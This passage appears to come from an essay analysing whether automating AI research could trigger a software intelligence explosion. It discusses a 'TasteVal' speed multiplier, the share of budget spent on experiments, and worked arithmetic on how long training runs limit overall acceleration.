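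This result assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

### Better experiments and long training runs

A high multiplier on TasteVal means less waiting, because the experiments ran one after another. But the models saved that time by choosing better experiments and learning from their real results, not by replacing those results with predictions. Their forecasts of scores were still only about halfway from a simple baseline to the noise floor. Those forecasts also seem to have improved fairly steadily, so better prediction of scores may not explain why the multiplier accelerated.

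The dispute about an intelligence explosion also concerns the much longer runs, lasting months, that train each new generation of AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this training time as a separate obstacle from the limited number of experiments that can run in parallel. It finds that both would slow progress but that there are plausible ways around them.

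Suppose a company spends 100 days on small experiments, one after another, and then 100 days training its next model. If TasteVal's multiplier of 2.3 applies to the small experiments, they take 43 days and the whole project takes 143 days instead of 200, which is 1.4 times as fast. Even perfect prediction of the small experiments would only double the speed, because training the model would still take 100 days.

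The best reply is that the small experiments may also lead to a more efficient way to train. If the new method halves the computing needed for the final run, the run takes 50 days on the same chips and the whole project takes 93. The company could instead keep the run at 100 days and train a more capable model. Each generation would then be a bigger improvement on the last, but the wait between generations would remain.
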